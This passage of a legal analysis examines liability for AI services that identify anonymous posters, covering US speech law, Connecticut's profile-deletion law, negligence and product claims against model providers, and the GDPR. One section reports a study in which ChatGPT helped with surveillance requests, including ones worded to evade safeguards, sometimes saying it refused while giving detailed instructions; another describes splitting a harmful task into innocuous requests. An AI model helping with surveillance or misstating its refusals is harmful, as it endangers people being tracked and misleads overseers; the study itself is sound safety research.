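The defence is much weaker when the report names the wrong person, because a private individual can generally recover damages for a negligent false statement. It is therefore strongest when the report is correct, as it was when a report led the stalker to the nurse's home.

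The integrator would also have to show that a report written by a model is speech. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. The issue may matter less here, because people at the integrator decide what the report should contain and sell it as the company's own product.

### Connecticut's law on deleting profiles

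Connecticut's 2026 privacy law tests these arguments directly. According to Inside Privacy (2026), the governor signed it on May 27, and its changes to the state's general privacy statute took effect on October 1. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Consumer Privacy and Protection* (2026) lets residents make a company delete:

- public information that the company has combined into a profile and made available on a public website, whether free or paid
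- public information that it offers for sale
- any inference it has generated from either of these

If the nurse lived in Hartford, they could ask the integrator to delete the address it took from land records and its conclusion that the nurse wrote the posts. The right to delete would cover the integrator's reports, even though they are not published on the open web, because the integrator offers the information for sale. California's exemption for public information gives the integrator much more room to dispute such a request.

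The nurse could also ask for a list of the third parties the integrator had sold their data to, subject to an exception for trade secrets. The list could reveal the employer or the stalker.

Separate rules require data brokers to register from January 1, 2027, and pay $2,500 a year. Proskauer's *From Data Brokers to DNA* (2026) lists people search and identity resolution among the affected businesses. A company that sells only government records does not have to register, but it loses this exemption if it combines the records into profiles on a public website or uses them to generate inferences. A seller could therefore lose its exemption by running a language model over county records.

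From October 2028, registered brokers must check a state deletion platform at least every 45 days. The platform covers "personal data", which still excludes most public information. However, the Connecticut General Assembly put data created by combining public and personal data back into the definition. The nurse might therefore need to send the integrator a separate request about a profile built entirely from public facts.

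The fine for breaking the registration and platform rules is up to $200 a day. It does not apply to violations of the right to delete profiles, which the attorney general enforces under Connecticut's unfair trade practices law. About 1.1% of Americans live in the state, so the example service would name roughly 80 residents a year.

In September 2026, Spokeo and other people-search companies sued Connecticut's attorney general in federal court. According to Law360's *Spokeo Says Conn. Privacy Law Targets Protected Speech*, their complaint says the "first-of-its-kind" law singles out companies that publish publicly available material and imposes "draconian penalties" for speech. That description fits the right to delete profiles. No court appears to have ruled on the case by early December.

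The statute's exemptions give the companies some support. Its broker rules exempt political committees, and they let unregistered companies sell access to newspapers or provide telephone directory services. A phone company could therefore supply an address without registering, while a people-search site could not. This resembles the unequal treatment that the Supreme Court objected to in the Vermont case. However, the exemptions apply only to the broker rules, not to the right to delete a profile.

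### How Connecticut could answer

Connecticut could make arguments like those New Jersey has made in defending Daniel's Law. The data brokers challenging that law say the trial judge effectively "rewrote" it to save it, according to Law360's *Atlas Data Privacy Corp, et al v. We Inform LLC, et al*.

The success of a free speech defence depends largely on how strictly the court examines the law. Under strict scrutiny, the state must have a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary, and few laws survive. Intermediate scrutiny requires an important interest and a reasonably close fit between that interest and the law. In a 2025 brief supporting Daniel's Law, the privacy group EPIC argued that courts apply intermediate scrutiny at most to laws on the commercial disclosure of personal information.

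EPIC also reads the Vermont decision as covering only laws that discriminate by viewpoint. That seems too narrow, because the majority also objected to distinctions based on content and speaker. But the majority added that a law that, like the federal health privacy statute, allowed disclosure in only a few well-justified circumstances would have presented a quite different case. Connecticut can argue that its law is closer to that model, since the right applies whatever the profile contains.

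A state might also argue that the reports are commercial speech, which normally receives intermediate scrutiny. That category fits the free previews that people-search sites use to sell subscriptions better than it fits the reports, which are the product rather than advertisements for it. Charging for a report does not by itself make it commercial speech, since newspapers are also sold and receive full protection.

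A better reply comes from *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985). A credit reporting agency had falsely told five subscribers that a building company was bankrupt. The Supreme Court allowed damages under a less demanding standard because the report did not involve a matter of public concern. The main opinion described it as speech solely in the interest of the agency and its business customers. A confidential report on the nurse, sold to one landlord, is much closer to that report than to a news story about a famous novelist.

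Courts have relied on the same reasoning to uphold parts of the FCRA. In *Trans Union v. FTC* (2001), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld an order that stopped Trans Union, a credit bureau, from selling marketing lists drawn from credit files. In *King v. General Information Services* (2012), a Pennsylvania judge upheld the FCRA's limit on reporting old negative information, even though the information could be true and come from public records. *King* came after the Vermont decision, so the integrator could not easily dismiss it as outdated.

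These precedents make a free speech challenge to the FCRA unlikely to succeed for the 7,000 searches run for employers and landlords. They help Connecticut less, because its law gives every resident a right to delete a profile, whatever the customer wants it for. The people-search companies can object that this right covers harmless profiles as well as dangerous ones, and that the same facts remain available at the town clerk's office.

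Connecticut could reply that combining the records causes a harm that the scattered records do not. An Illinois judge accepted a similar argument in 2021, in a lawsuit against Clearview AI over facial templates made from public photographs. The judge gave the company's activity some First Amendment protection but applied intermediate scrutiny and refused to dismiss the case. An integrator could try to distinguish that case because a facial template is a measurement rather than a statement about somebody's life.

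Safety is probably the state's most compelling interest, but it may not be enough. *WVa Judge Blocks Private Suits Under State's Daniel's Law* reports that a federal trial judge found West Virginia's private right to sue people-search sites unconstitutional because it regulated speech by its content. The state's appeal failed in October 2026. In the New Jersey case, the Third Circuit noted that liability without fault might be unconstitutional at any level of scrutiny, according to Klein Moynihan Turco's *Daniel's Law Constitutionality Challenge Update*. Connecticut could answer, as New Jersey can, that a company has no duty until it receives a request.

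Connecticut could also argue that privacy protects speech. The Supreme Court has recognised a right to speak anonymously, and people who expect a landlord or employer to identify them may stop posting. Courts already protect anonymity when someone demands a poster's name from a website. Under *Dendrite v. Doe*, an influential 2001 New Jersey decision, that person must try to notify the poster, identify the unlawful statements and produce evidence for the claim. The judge must also weigh the claim against the poster's right to anonymity. An employer who buys the name from an integrator doesn't have to go through any of these steps.

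## When the model provider is answerable

The integrator has been the main defendant so far, but it may be too small to pay a large judgment. The model provider is usually much richer, and its model produced the name, so a lawyer for the nurse or the wrongly named applicant would look for a way to sue the provider too.

There are five possible routes. How far each one reaches depends on which of the four arrangements produced the report:

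| Route | Integrator with a hosted model | Data seller with a built-in model | General assistant | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct coverage | Unlikely | Only if the data seller trained the model | Possible | No |
| Supplying the means for deception | If the provider knew, or supplied false claims | Same | The provider answers for its own deception | Only if the provider supplied false claims |
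| Negligence | Difficult without a warning | Difficult without a warning | Best chance, after a warning | Very difficult |
| Product liability | Mainly for physical injury | Same, and easier if the companies built the product together | Mainly for physical injury | Mainly for physical injury |
| Acting as the employer's agent | Untested | Untested for an outside provider | Possible if it screens applicants | No |

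### When the assistant compiles the profile itself

When Grok gave out home addresses, xAI was acting as the integrator because its product selected the sources, ran the searches and wrote the answer. The laws already discussed could apply directly to a provider in that position.

The main obstacle to holding a model provider liable under the FCRA is showing its purpose. A general assistant assembles information about people, often for a subscription fee, but it also writes code and suggests recipes. A provider that bans tenant and job screening, and enforces the ban, could rely on the *Kidd* decision, which protected Thomson Reuters. It would lose much of that protection if it advertised the assistant to recruiters as a way to check applicants. An employer who types "should I hire this person?" reveals the purpose of that one search, but the statutory test is what the business regularly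 sets out to do.

Under California's data broker law, a large provider would easily count as a "business" because of its revenue, and it has no direct relationship with the nurse. But it could deny that it sells the nurse's information, since subscribers pay the same fee whatever they ask. No California decision appears to settle this.

If the assistant names the wrong person, that person could sue for defamation. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT had told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The journalist didn't believe it and published nothing. In 2025, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT carried warnings about errors and partly because Walters had not shown that the company was negligent. A rental applicant would have a better case if the landlord believed a false answer about them, although such warnings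 would still weaken it.

A model provider is much less likely to be covered directly when an integrator stands between it and the customer. The provider's hosted model evaluates the nurse's posts, so the provider does more than a company that only sells software. However, its business is selling access to a model, and the integrator decides what to ask and what to sell. A data seller that trains its own model is also the provider, so holding it liable doesn't require a separate legal basis.

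### Supplying the means for someone else's deception

The FTC can pursue a company that gives others the means to mislead the public, even if the company misleads nobody itself. It tried this in 2024 against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could draft customer reviews. The FTC said some subscribers produced hundreds, and in some cases tens of thousands, of reviews that potentially contained false information. Rytr agreed to stop offering the review service.

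On December 22, 2025, the agency reversed itself by a vote of 2–0. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* recognises at least three situations in which a supplier may be liable:

1. It gives sellers deceptive marketing material, which they use on consumers.
2. Its product is inherently deceptive.
3. It knows, or has reason to know, that the particular customer will use the product to violate Section 5.

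Rytr fitted none of them. The complaint did not allege that anyone had published the reviews, and an editable first draft has honest uses. The order adopts the argument from Ferguson's earlier dissent that the case against Rytr would equally condemn the makers of pencils, printers and smartphones.

The comparison is somewhat too favorable to a hosted service, which can read its customers' requests, while a pencil manufacturer cannot read what its customers write. But a provider can see a request without knowing that it will lead to a violation. If the example integrator sent its provider 10,000 requests to name account holders, the provider could see from its logs what the integrator was doing, but not that it advertised a misleading "90% accuracy" to landlords.

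The first situation may be the more realistic danger for a provider. Suppose it tells integrators that its model identifies people with 90% precision, but it measured that figure on accounts whose owners had linked to their LinkedIn pages. If the integrators repeat the figure to customers, the provider has supplied the deceptive claim. This could also happen with open weights, because providers publish test results when they release a model.

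In the order, the commission also rejected the charge that Rytr had acted unfairly, because the complaint had not shown a likely injury or properly weighed the tool's benefits. A case over attribution could offer better evidence of injury, because researchers have measured how often agents name the wrong person. Still, the nurse cannot sue under Section 5, and the current commission probably wouldn't bring a borderline case against a model provider, since it called the original settlement an undue burden on AI innovation.

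### Negligence and the customer's own wrong

The integrator that sold the report and the stalker who used it both come between a hosted provider and an attack on the nurse. Courts often treat a deliberate crime as relieving earlier parties of responsibility, unless the defendant should have foreseen the crime and guarded against it. This exception allowed the New Hampshire court to impose a duty on an information broker.

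A model provider knows in a general way that some people will misuse its product, but a court could easily find that knowledge too vague to make the provider liable. The provider serves thousands of businesses and may not know that a particular customer sells home addresses to strangers.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida took a broader view of duty. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, died by suicide after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, Google and others. Under Florida law, a company must take care when its activity creates a foreseeable risk to others that it can control. The judge held that Garcia had alleged enough to meet this test, because she claimed the defendants knew the dangers when they released the app. An Ohio court might well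 require more before holding a provider responsible for a stalker's actions.

A warning can make a specific crime foreseeable. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI in California, alleging that her ex-boyfriend stalked her and used ChatGPT to plan violence. She alleges that OpenAI's automated system flagged and deactivated his account in August 2025, but that an employee reviewed and restored it the next day. She says she later reported him herself. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, OpenAI acknowledged that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" but allegedly took no further action.

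A judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until May 6 and hand over the man's chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI said it had suspended the account when it first learned of the situation on April 8, the day before she sued. The temporary order did not decide whether the company was liable.

OpenAI has a simpler defence where it received no such warning. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

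The nurse's position resembles the Florida State case unless somebody had told the provider about the integrator. If an earlier victim had written to the provider, naming the integrator and describing what its customers were doing, the provider would find it much harder to argue that the next attack was unforeseeable.

The nurse could also accuse the provider of aiding and abetting the integrator. She would have to show that the integrator committed a wrong, and that the provider actually knew of it and substantially helped. Ignoring warning signs isn't enough. In Garcia's case, the judge found it plausible that Google knew of the danger, because its researchers had allegedly studied the risks of an earlier model on which Character.AI was built.

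The judge also distinguished Google from Twitter, which the Supreme Court refused in 2023 to hold liable for helping ISIS. Twitter had offered ISIS the same service as everyone else, while Google had allegedly tailored its computing services to Character Technologies' needs. A model provider looks more like Google if its engineers helped the integrator correctly name more people, and more like Twitter if it only sold standard access.

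### Treating the model as a defective product

Product liability lets an injured person sue the maker of a defective product, often without proving carelessness. But courts generally refuse to treat ideas and information as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit rejected claims by readers who became critically ill after relying on a mushroom guide. The court distinguished the guide from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, like a compass.

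An attribution could fit either comparison, because the integrator sells it as the result of a technical process but the customer receives a statement about a person.

The judge in Garcia tried to separate the app's design from its content. Setzer's mother could sue over the lack of age checks and the chatbots' humanlike mannerisms, but not over ideas expressed in the conversations. The judge relied partly on a Florida case in which the court treated Lyft's app as a product after a plaintiff claimed the app had distracted a driver. Courts disagree about whether apps are products, and a California court had said Facebook was more like a service.

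The nurse could complain about the model's design, arguing perhaps that it should refuse to identify private individuals or abstain when the evidence is weak. The provider would reply that the injury came from the name itself, which is information. In Garcia's case, the judge accepted that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the design. That reasoning favors plaintiffs, since a lawyer could describe almost any harmful answer as the result of a design choice.

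#### Suppliers of components

When an integrator sells the finished service, the model is only one component. In Florida, a component supplier is liable in either of two situations:

- The component was itself defective and caused the harm.
- The supplier substantially participated in building the component into the finished product, and that integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

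Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to Character.AI and supplied computing power that the app could not run without. The judge held that these allegations were enough to proceed against Google as a component supplier. Merely publishing similar technology that others copied would not have made Google a component supplier.

Under the second test, selling ordinary access to a hosted model probably isn't substantial participation. A provider that helps a data seller design a profile-building agent, tune it and test it on real people would be more exposed to liability. The built-in arrangement may therefore be riskier for an outside provider than the example service, even though customers see only the data seller's brand.

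#### The missing physical injury

Product liability mainly compensates for physical injury and property damage. The applicant who lost a flat suffered financial and reputational harm. Under the economic loss rule, courts generally leave purely financial losses to contract law, but the applicant has no contract with the provider. Courts also rarely award product liability damages for a loss of privacy alone, such as when a stranger obtains someone's address. Damages for emotional distress alone are difficult to win too, because many states require a physical injury or immediate physical danger.

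A wrong name is good evidence of a defect, but it usually causes harm that product liability does not cover. If a correct name leads to a physical attack, the law covers that harm, but the provider can say that the model worked perfectly. The nurse would then have to prove that identifying private people on request is itself a defect.

The Garcia ruling will not resolve these questions, because the court took the allegations as true and the parties told it in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle. The woman suing OpenAI over her ex-boyfriend also claims defective design and failure to warn, so another court may consider the theory in her case.

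### Acting as the employer's agent

Discrimination law offers a route to liability that does not depend on physical injury. The leading case is *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

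Workday argued that it was only a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin answered that federal discrimination laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents. A vendor can be an agent if employers delegate a traditional hiring function to it, such as rejecting candidates, whether a person or an algorithm performs that function.

Lin tested Workday's position with an example in which a vendor secretly designs its software to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers don't know, so they are not intentionally discriminating, and if the vendor isn't an agent, nobody is liable. Lin also said that if an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out older applicants, the company that made the spreadsheet program is not the employer's agent, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

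In June 2026, Lin also allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday's liability under that law does not depend on its customers' liability. Lin relied on *Raines v US Healthworks Medical Group*, in which the California Supreme Court held in 2023 that a business acting as an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own conduct.

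Lin held that the California law could apply even if the applicant and the job were elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also have their headquarters in California. If one of them counted as an employer's agent, an applicant in Ohio might be able to sue it under that law.

Whether a model provider would count as an agent is a harder question. In the example service, the employer delegates the search to the integrator and may not know which model it uses. The integrator could be an agent if the employer automatically rejected anyone the integrator reported. To treat the provider as an agent too, a court would have to follow the delegation one step further, and Lin's rulings do not do that. A general assistant is closer to Workday if an employer gives it applications and lets it decide who gets an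 interview. A provider that releases open weights is closer to the spreadsheet company, because it runs nothing for the employer.

The applicant must also show discrimination, and being mistaken for a stranger is not enough. The nurse might have a claim if the posts mentioned medical treatment. In June, Judge Lin let one plaintiff pursue a claim that Workday's software screened people out using "proxy indicators" of illness, such as medical leave. A model that infers poor health from anonymous posts could produce the same kind of evidence.

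Workday denies the allegations and told Reuters that its tools look only at job qualifications and do not make hiring decisions, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The case is still at the stage of deciding what the plaintiffs may try to prove. It also concerns employment law, so it offers little guidance on the 3,000 searches for landlords and none on the 3,000 for private individuals.

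### What usage policies forbid

Several of these routes depend on what the provider knew and could have prevented. Its usage policy is usually the first piece of evidence. The versions below date from December 2024 to October 2025. Providers revise these policies often, so a court would need the version in force at the time of the search.

| Provider | Tracking | Profiling and identification |
|---|---|---|
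| OpenAI, October 2025 | Bans monitoring people's private or sensitive information without authorisation | Bans classifying people by social behaviour or personal traits, including inferring sensitive attributes |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Bans tracking a person's location or communications without consent | Bans scoring people's trustworthiness without notice or consent, and collecting private contact details without permission |
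| Google, December 2024 | Bans tracking or monitoring people without consent | Bans using personal data without legally required consent |
| Meta, for Llama 4, April 2025 | Bans harassment and other unlawful conduct | Bans inferring private information, including identity, without a legal right to do so |

The example service would probably break OpenAI's rule on profiling. It could more plausibly argue that it complies with Google's and Meta's rules, because US law often requires no consent to analyse public posts. Meta's wording comes closest to describing attribution, but customers can run the model it covers without Meta seeing their requests.

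A strict policy can help a provider in court by supporting the argument that it never intended anyone to use its model for screening or stalking, but it can also hurt, because it proves that the provider foresaw the danger. As with Spokeo's disclaimer, much would depend on whether the provider enforced its own rule. It would look careful if it had suspended other integrators for the same conduct, but if it had never suspended anybody, it might struggle to show that the policy had a purpose.

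### How one assistant answered surveillance requests

Policies are only useful if the product follows them. Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, tested ChatGPT's public website between March and May 2026 with 110 requests related to surveillance. Half were in plain language, and half used wording designed to get around the model's safeguards. The study counted how often ChatGPT gave substantive help:

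| Type of request | Substantive help | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language | 33 of 55 | 60% |
| Designed to evade safeguards | 40 of 55 | 73% |

A person read every answer. ChatGPT sometimes said it was refusing and then gave detailed instructions anyway, so software that only looked for a refusal would have missed these cases. The answers that helped with the request rarely mentioned OpenAI's policies or suggested a more private alternative.

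According to the study, these percentages describe the chosen requests and not the model. Hussain adjusted the requests after pilot tests and never meant them to represent what ordinary users ask, so the results do not show that ChatGPT helps with 60% of all surveillance requests. The two groups of requests also covered different scenarios, so the gap between 60% and 73% does not measure the effect of the evasive wording.

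Only 17 of the 110 requests were about profiling, locating or identifying individuals. The rest covered subjects such as camera networks and disinformation, and some could have come from an engineer doing ordinary work. Explaining how a system might work is also much less direct help than giving a stalker the nurse's address. ChatGPT declined when Sherman asked it for a home address.

For a negligence claim, the study is therefore better evidence that OpenAI had notice of the weakness than of how often its safeguards fail. Now that the study is public, OpenAI could hardly say that nobody had shown its safeguards to be uneven in this area. A plaintiff would still have to show that the weakness existed in the version the customer used and contributed to the injury.

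### Why a provider may not notice

A provider's safeguards screen the material that reaches them. If a customer asks a model to find a named woman's new address because she has blocked his number, the purpose is obvious. If the same job is split into smaller tasks, each may look like routine research or editing, and no single request reveals the purpose. Ko and colleagues found that a model may identify someone even when it isn't asked for a name.

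The provider may not see the whole task, because the integrator gets the address elsewhere and may never pass on the customer's reasons. Some business customers also have agreements under which the provider keeps no copy of their requests, so it can't easily look for patterns in them later.

A provider that sees only harmless fragments probably lacks the actual knowledge needed for aiding and abetting, but negligence depends on what a reasonable provider would have noticed. A jury might excuse a provider for missing one disguised request from a private individual, but not 10,000 similar jobs from a single business account. The provider could have asked that business what it was building before giving it access.

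Monitoring users more closely can increase a provider's legal risk. In the suit over the ex-boyfriend, the alleged alert and human review are among the most damaging facts against OpenAI, and a company that did no monitoring would have no such record. Negligence law weakens the incentive to avoid monitoring, because a company can also be liable for what it should have known, but the rule on aiding and abetting does not weaken it.

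### Open-weight models

Once a customer has downloaded a model, the provider cannot see the requests or suspend the account. It can write rules into the licence, as Meta does, and sue a customer who breaks them. But it first has to learn of the breach, and the only evidence may be on the customer's computer.

A negligence claim would therefore have to concern the decision to release the model. The Florida duty applies only to a company in a position to control the risk, and this provider had most of its control before the release. It could have tested whether the model identified private people and trained it to refuse to do so. But customers can remove such training fairly cheaply, so a court might doubt that it would have protected the nurse.

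The provider would also deny that its release made any difference. If several comparable models were available, the customer could have used another one. The nurse would probably have to show that this model was noticeably better at attribution, or that its safeguards were unusually weak.

Product liability fits better in one respect. A company that makes car brakes cannot watch the driver, but it may still be liable if the brakes were defective when it sold them. Downloadable weights are also more like a component than the published techniques in Garcia's case are, because the customer runs what the provider made. The provider could reply that it gave the model away, or that the customer substantially altered it by training it further. Either reply could defeat a strict liability claim, which normally requires a commercial seller and a product that reached the user without substantial change.

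Many customers use open-weight models without downloading them, because cloud companies run the models as a paid service. A company that runs a model this way can keep logs and cut off customers, even though it didn't train the model. For negligence, its position is closer to that of a hosted-model provider than the original developer's is. A plaintiff who assumes that nobody monitors the use of open-weight models could overlook the company with the best records.

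If the employer runs the model on its own machine, no outside company handles the request, so the model provider has no logs to hand over. The nurse may then have to prove from the employer's files alone that anyone used the model.

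## The same service under European law

In the United States, the integrator's duties depend on why the customer wants the report, what kind of company the integrator is and, in some states, whether the underlying facts were public. These differences matter much less under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It covers businesses that process personal data, meaning information about an identifiable living person, even if the information is public, inferred or wrong.

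Suppose the nurse lives in Munich and the American integrator sells its reports in Germany. The GDPR applies to a company with no EU office if it offers goods or services to the people whose data it processes, or monitors their behaviour in the EU. The integrator offers the nurse nothing, so a regulator would probably rely on monitoring. Analysing years of posts to profile their author seems to count as monitoring, though the integrator could argue that a single search is too brief.

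### Whether posts without a name are personal data

The integrator might argue that the nurse's posts are not personal data until the model produces a name. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, considered a related argument in *EDPS v SRB* (summarised in Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, 2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and passed comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which had no key to the codes. Some of the people who had commented complained that the SRB had not told them about Deloitte.

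The legal journal eucrim reports that the court treated the comments as personal data because opinions relate to the person who holds them. The coded comments could remain personal data for the SRB even if Deloitte could not identify anyone. Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data* explains that they were not automatically personal data for every recipient. That depended on whether the recipient could realistically identify the author.

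The example integrator is in a worse position than Deloitte because it sells identification. The GDPR's preamble says to consider the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify a person, including their cost and the time they take. A search that costs a few dollars is clearly such a means. As models get cheaper and better, more anonymous text becomes personal data without any change in the law.

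The integrator's best argument is that it tried and failed to identify who wrote the posts in searches that end without a name, about 2,570 a year in the earlier estimate. However, it cannot know that a search will fail before it processes the posts, and someone might later identify the writer with a newer model or a customer's shortlist.

The model provider also receives posts without names. It would struggle to compare itself to Deloitte, because its own model produces the name.

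### Controllers and processors

The GDPR gives most duties to the controller, which is whoever decides why and how to process the data. A processor handles data on a controller's instructions and has fewer duties. Companies that make those decisions together are joint controllers.

| Arrangement | Controller of the search | Likely processor | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrator with a hosted model | Integrator | Model provider | Whether the customer is a joint controller |
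| Data seller with a built-in model | Data seller | Outside AI company, if there is one | Whether the customer is a joint controller |
| General assistant | Model provider | Usually none | Whether an employer using it is a joint controller |
| Open-weight model | Customer | Cloud company, if it runs the model | Whether a private customer is exempt |

The data seller in the first arrangement is also a controller of its own database. A model provider that keeps the nurse's posts to train its models becomes a controller for that training, because the integrator did not choose that use. A developer of open weights is not a controller of searches it knows nothing about, though it may be a controller of any personal data in its training set.

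An employer or landlord who picks the account and orders the search helps decide its purpose, so a court could well find joint control. In a 2018 case about Facebook fan pages, the Court of Justice held that an organisation can be a joint controller without access to the data. A private individual looking for a former partner may fall under the GDPR's exemption for purely personal or household activities, but the exemption does not cover the company that sells the report.

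### A platform's own duties

The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Russmedia* that a website can control the data in material its users post. According to the *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), someone had posted an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace falsely stating that a woman offered sexual services, with her photographs and phone number. The marketplace removed it within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it.

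The court held that the marketplace was a controller of the personal data in the advertisement, which reached the public only because of the marketplace. The marketplace must identify advertisements containing sensitive data before it publishes them, and check that the advertiser is the person described or has that person's explicit consent. If neither is the case, it must generally refuse to publish them. It must also try to prevent other sites from copying those advertisements.

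EU law normally protects hosts from liability for users' content until they know about it, but the court held that this protection does not override the GDPR. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the same rules now appear in the Digital Services Act. The result is almost the opposite of the one under Section 230, where the main issue would be the source of the content.

The example integrator writes its own conclusions, so it would be a controller even without this ruling. *Russmedia* matters more to people-search sites that publish material from users, though its scope is uncertain. Linklaters' *Does Russmedia mean indeterminate liability for online platforms?* notes that the marketplace had reserved the right to copy, modify and transfer users' content for its own commercial purposes. A site with narrower terms might have a better defence. The ruling also may not cover a report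 sent privately to one landlord, because that report is not published.

### Whether a legitimate interest can justify attribution

A controller needs a legal basis for processing personal data. The nurse has not consented and has no contract with the integrator, which leaves "legitimate interests" as the realistic option. The controller must show that it or someone else has a legitimate interest, that the processing is necessary for that interest, and that the person's interests and rights do not outweigh it.

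Identifying somebody can pass this test. In *Rīgas satiksme* (2017), a taxi passenger opened a door into a passing trolleybus, and the trolleybus company wanted the passenger's identity so that it could sue. The Court of Justice accepted that as a legitimate interest. Someone threatened by an anonymous account could make a similar argument, although they may be able to go to the police or a court instead.

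An employer who wants to know what applicants write anonymously has a weaker case. Hiring suitable staff is a legitimate aim, but interviews and references serve it without exposing anyone's anonymous writing. The balance also depends on what people reasonably expect, and someone who writes anonymously expects that an employer will not buy their name. The integrator would therefore probably fail the test for most of its 7,000 employer and landlord searches. It might pass for a few of the private searches if it examined each customer's reasons first.

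### Telling the identified person

A company that gets personal data from somewhere other than the person it describes must normally tell that person within a month, and no later than when it first discloses the data to someone else. In the notice, the company must say who it is, why it is processing the data, where the data came from and who will receive it, and must mention the right to object.

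European law would change the stalker example a great deal, because the integrator would have to tell the nurse about the report by the time it delivered the report. A duty to notify people of every sale might destroy the market for secret searches even if regulators never imposed a fine.

Notice is not required if it is impossible, would take disproportionate effort, or would seriously impair the purpose of the processing. The last exception might cover a harassment victim gathering evidence. The integrator would struggle to claim disproportionate effort, because it sells contact details for the people it has to notify.

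Even if the integrator removed the nurse's username before sending the posts to its model provider, it would probably still have to disclose the provider as a recipient. In the SRB case, as the law firm De Bandt explains, the court assessed the duty to inform from the collector's position at the time of collection, so it made no difference whether Deloitte could later identify the people who wrote the comments. Those comments were collected directly from the people who wrote them, but the same reasoning would probably apply here.

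### Inferred sensitive traits

The GDPR generally prohibits processing data that reveals someone's health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and certain other traits. To process such data, the controller needs a specific exception, such as explicit consent, and a legitimate interest is not enough.

Inferences can fall under the prohibition too. In 2022, the Court of Justice held that publishing the name of an official's partner could indirectly disclose the official's sexual orientation. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), it added that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. If the model infers that the account's author has depression and then names the wrong nurse, the integrator has still processed health data about that nurse. "Recently divorced" is not on the list, but a former spouse's name might reveal information that is.

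The integrator would rely on the exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public". The nurse published a post about their medical treatment, but under a pseudonym. *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* requires a clear intention to make the information available to the general public. A court could find that the nurse intended to make the treatment public but not the fact that they were the person who received it, which seems the better view. The FTC's chairman would let a company sell conclusions that it draws from lawfully obtained facts, but under the GDPR the company needs a separate justification for those conclusions.

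### Scores that other companies rely on

In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice considered a business that supplies a score but does not make the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a woman a score, and a bank refused her a loan. She asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, but the agency disclosed only general information.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. SCHUFA argued that the bank made the decision. In 2023, the CJEU held that calculating the score was itself such a decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* reports that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The court also worried about a gap in protection, because the bank could not explain a calculation that only SCHUFA understood.

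According to Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, the ruling puts Article 22 duties on the agency as well as the lender. The practice is unlawful unless an exception applies, even if the person has not objected, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*.

If the employer's software rejects every applicant whom the integrator names, the integrator's attribution is probably a decision under Article 22 too. If a manager reads the posts, asks the applicant about them and sometimes hires the person anyway, Article 22 probably does not apply. The integrator may not know how its customers use its attributions, so it has a reason to ask. It could also try to argue that the ruling covers predictions about future payments, such as the credit score in that case, but not claims about who wrote some posts.

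A later case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), gives people subject to such decisions a right to an understandable explanation of how the company used their data. A company that considers the details a trade secret must let a court or regulator weigh the secret against the person's rights. The integrator could not refuse an explanation just because somebody else owns the model.

### Compensation under Article 82

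Anyone harmed by a breach of the GDPR can claim compensation from a controller or processor under Article 82. A controller involved in the processing is liable unless it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the harm. A processor is liable only if it broke the GDPR's specific rules for processors or ignored the controller's lawful instructions. The model provider in the example would usually not be liable unless it used the posts for its own purposes or failed to secure them.

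If several companies are responsible for harm from the same processing, each owes the nurse the whole amount. A company that pays it all can recover the others' shares. The nurse could sue a German employer and leave it to pursue the American integrator. If the integrator has no money, the employer bears the loss.

The data seller would argue that it was not involved in the same processing, because it sold an address before the integrator combined anything. That argument could succeed if the seller responded to an ordinary request for a record, but it would be less convincing if the seller had designed its lookup for attribution services.

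Article 82 of the GDPR covers distress and other non-material damage. *Österreichische Post* (2023) began when Austria's postal company used an algorithm to infer people's political leanings. One man was upset to learn that it had linked him to a party, although the company had not shared this with anyone. The Court of Justice held that a breach alone does not entitle someone to compensation. The person must prove damage, but the damage does not have to meet a threshold of seriousness.

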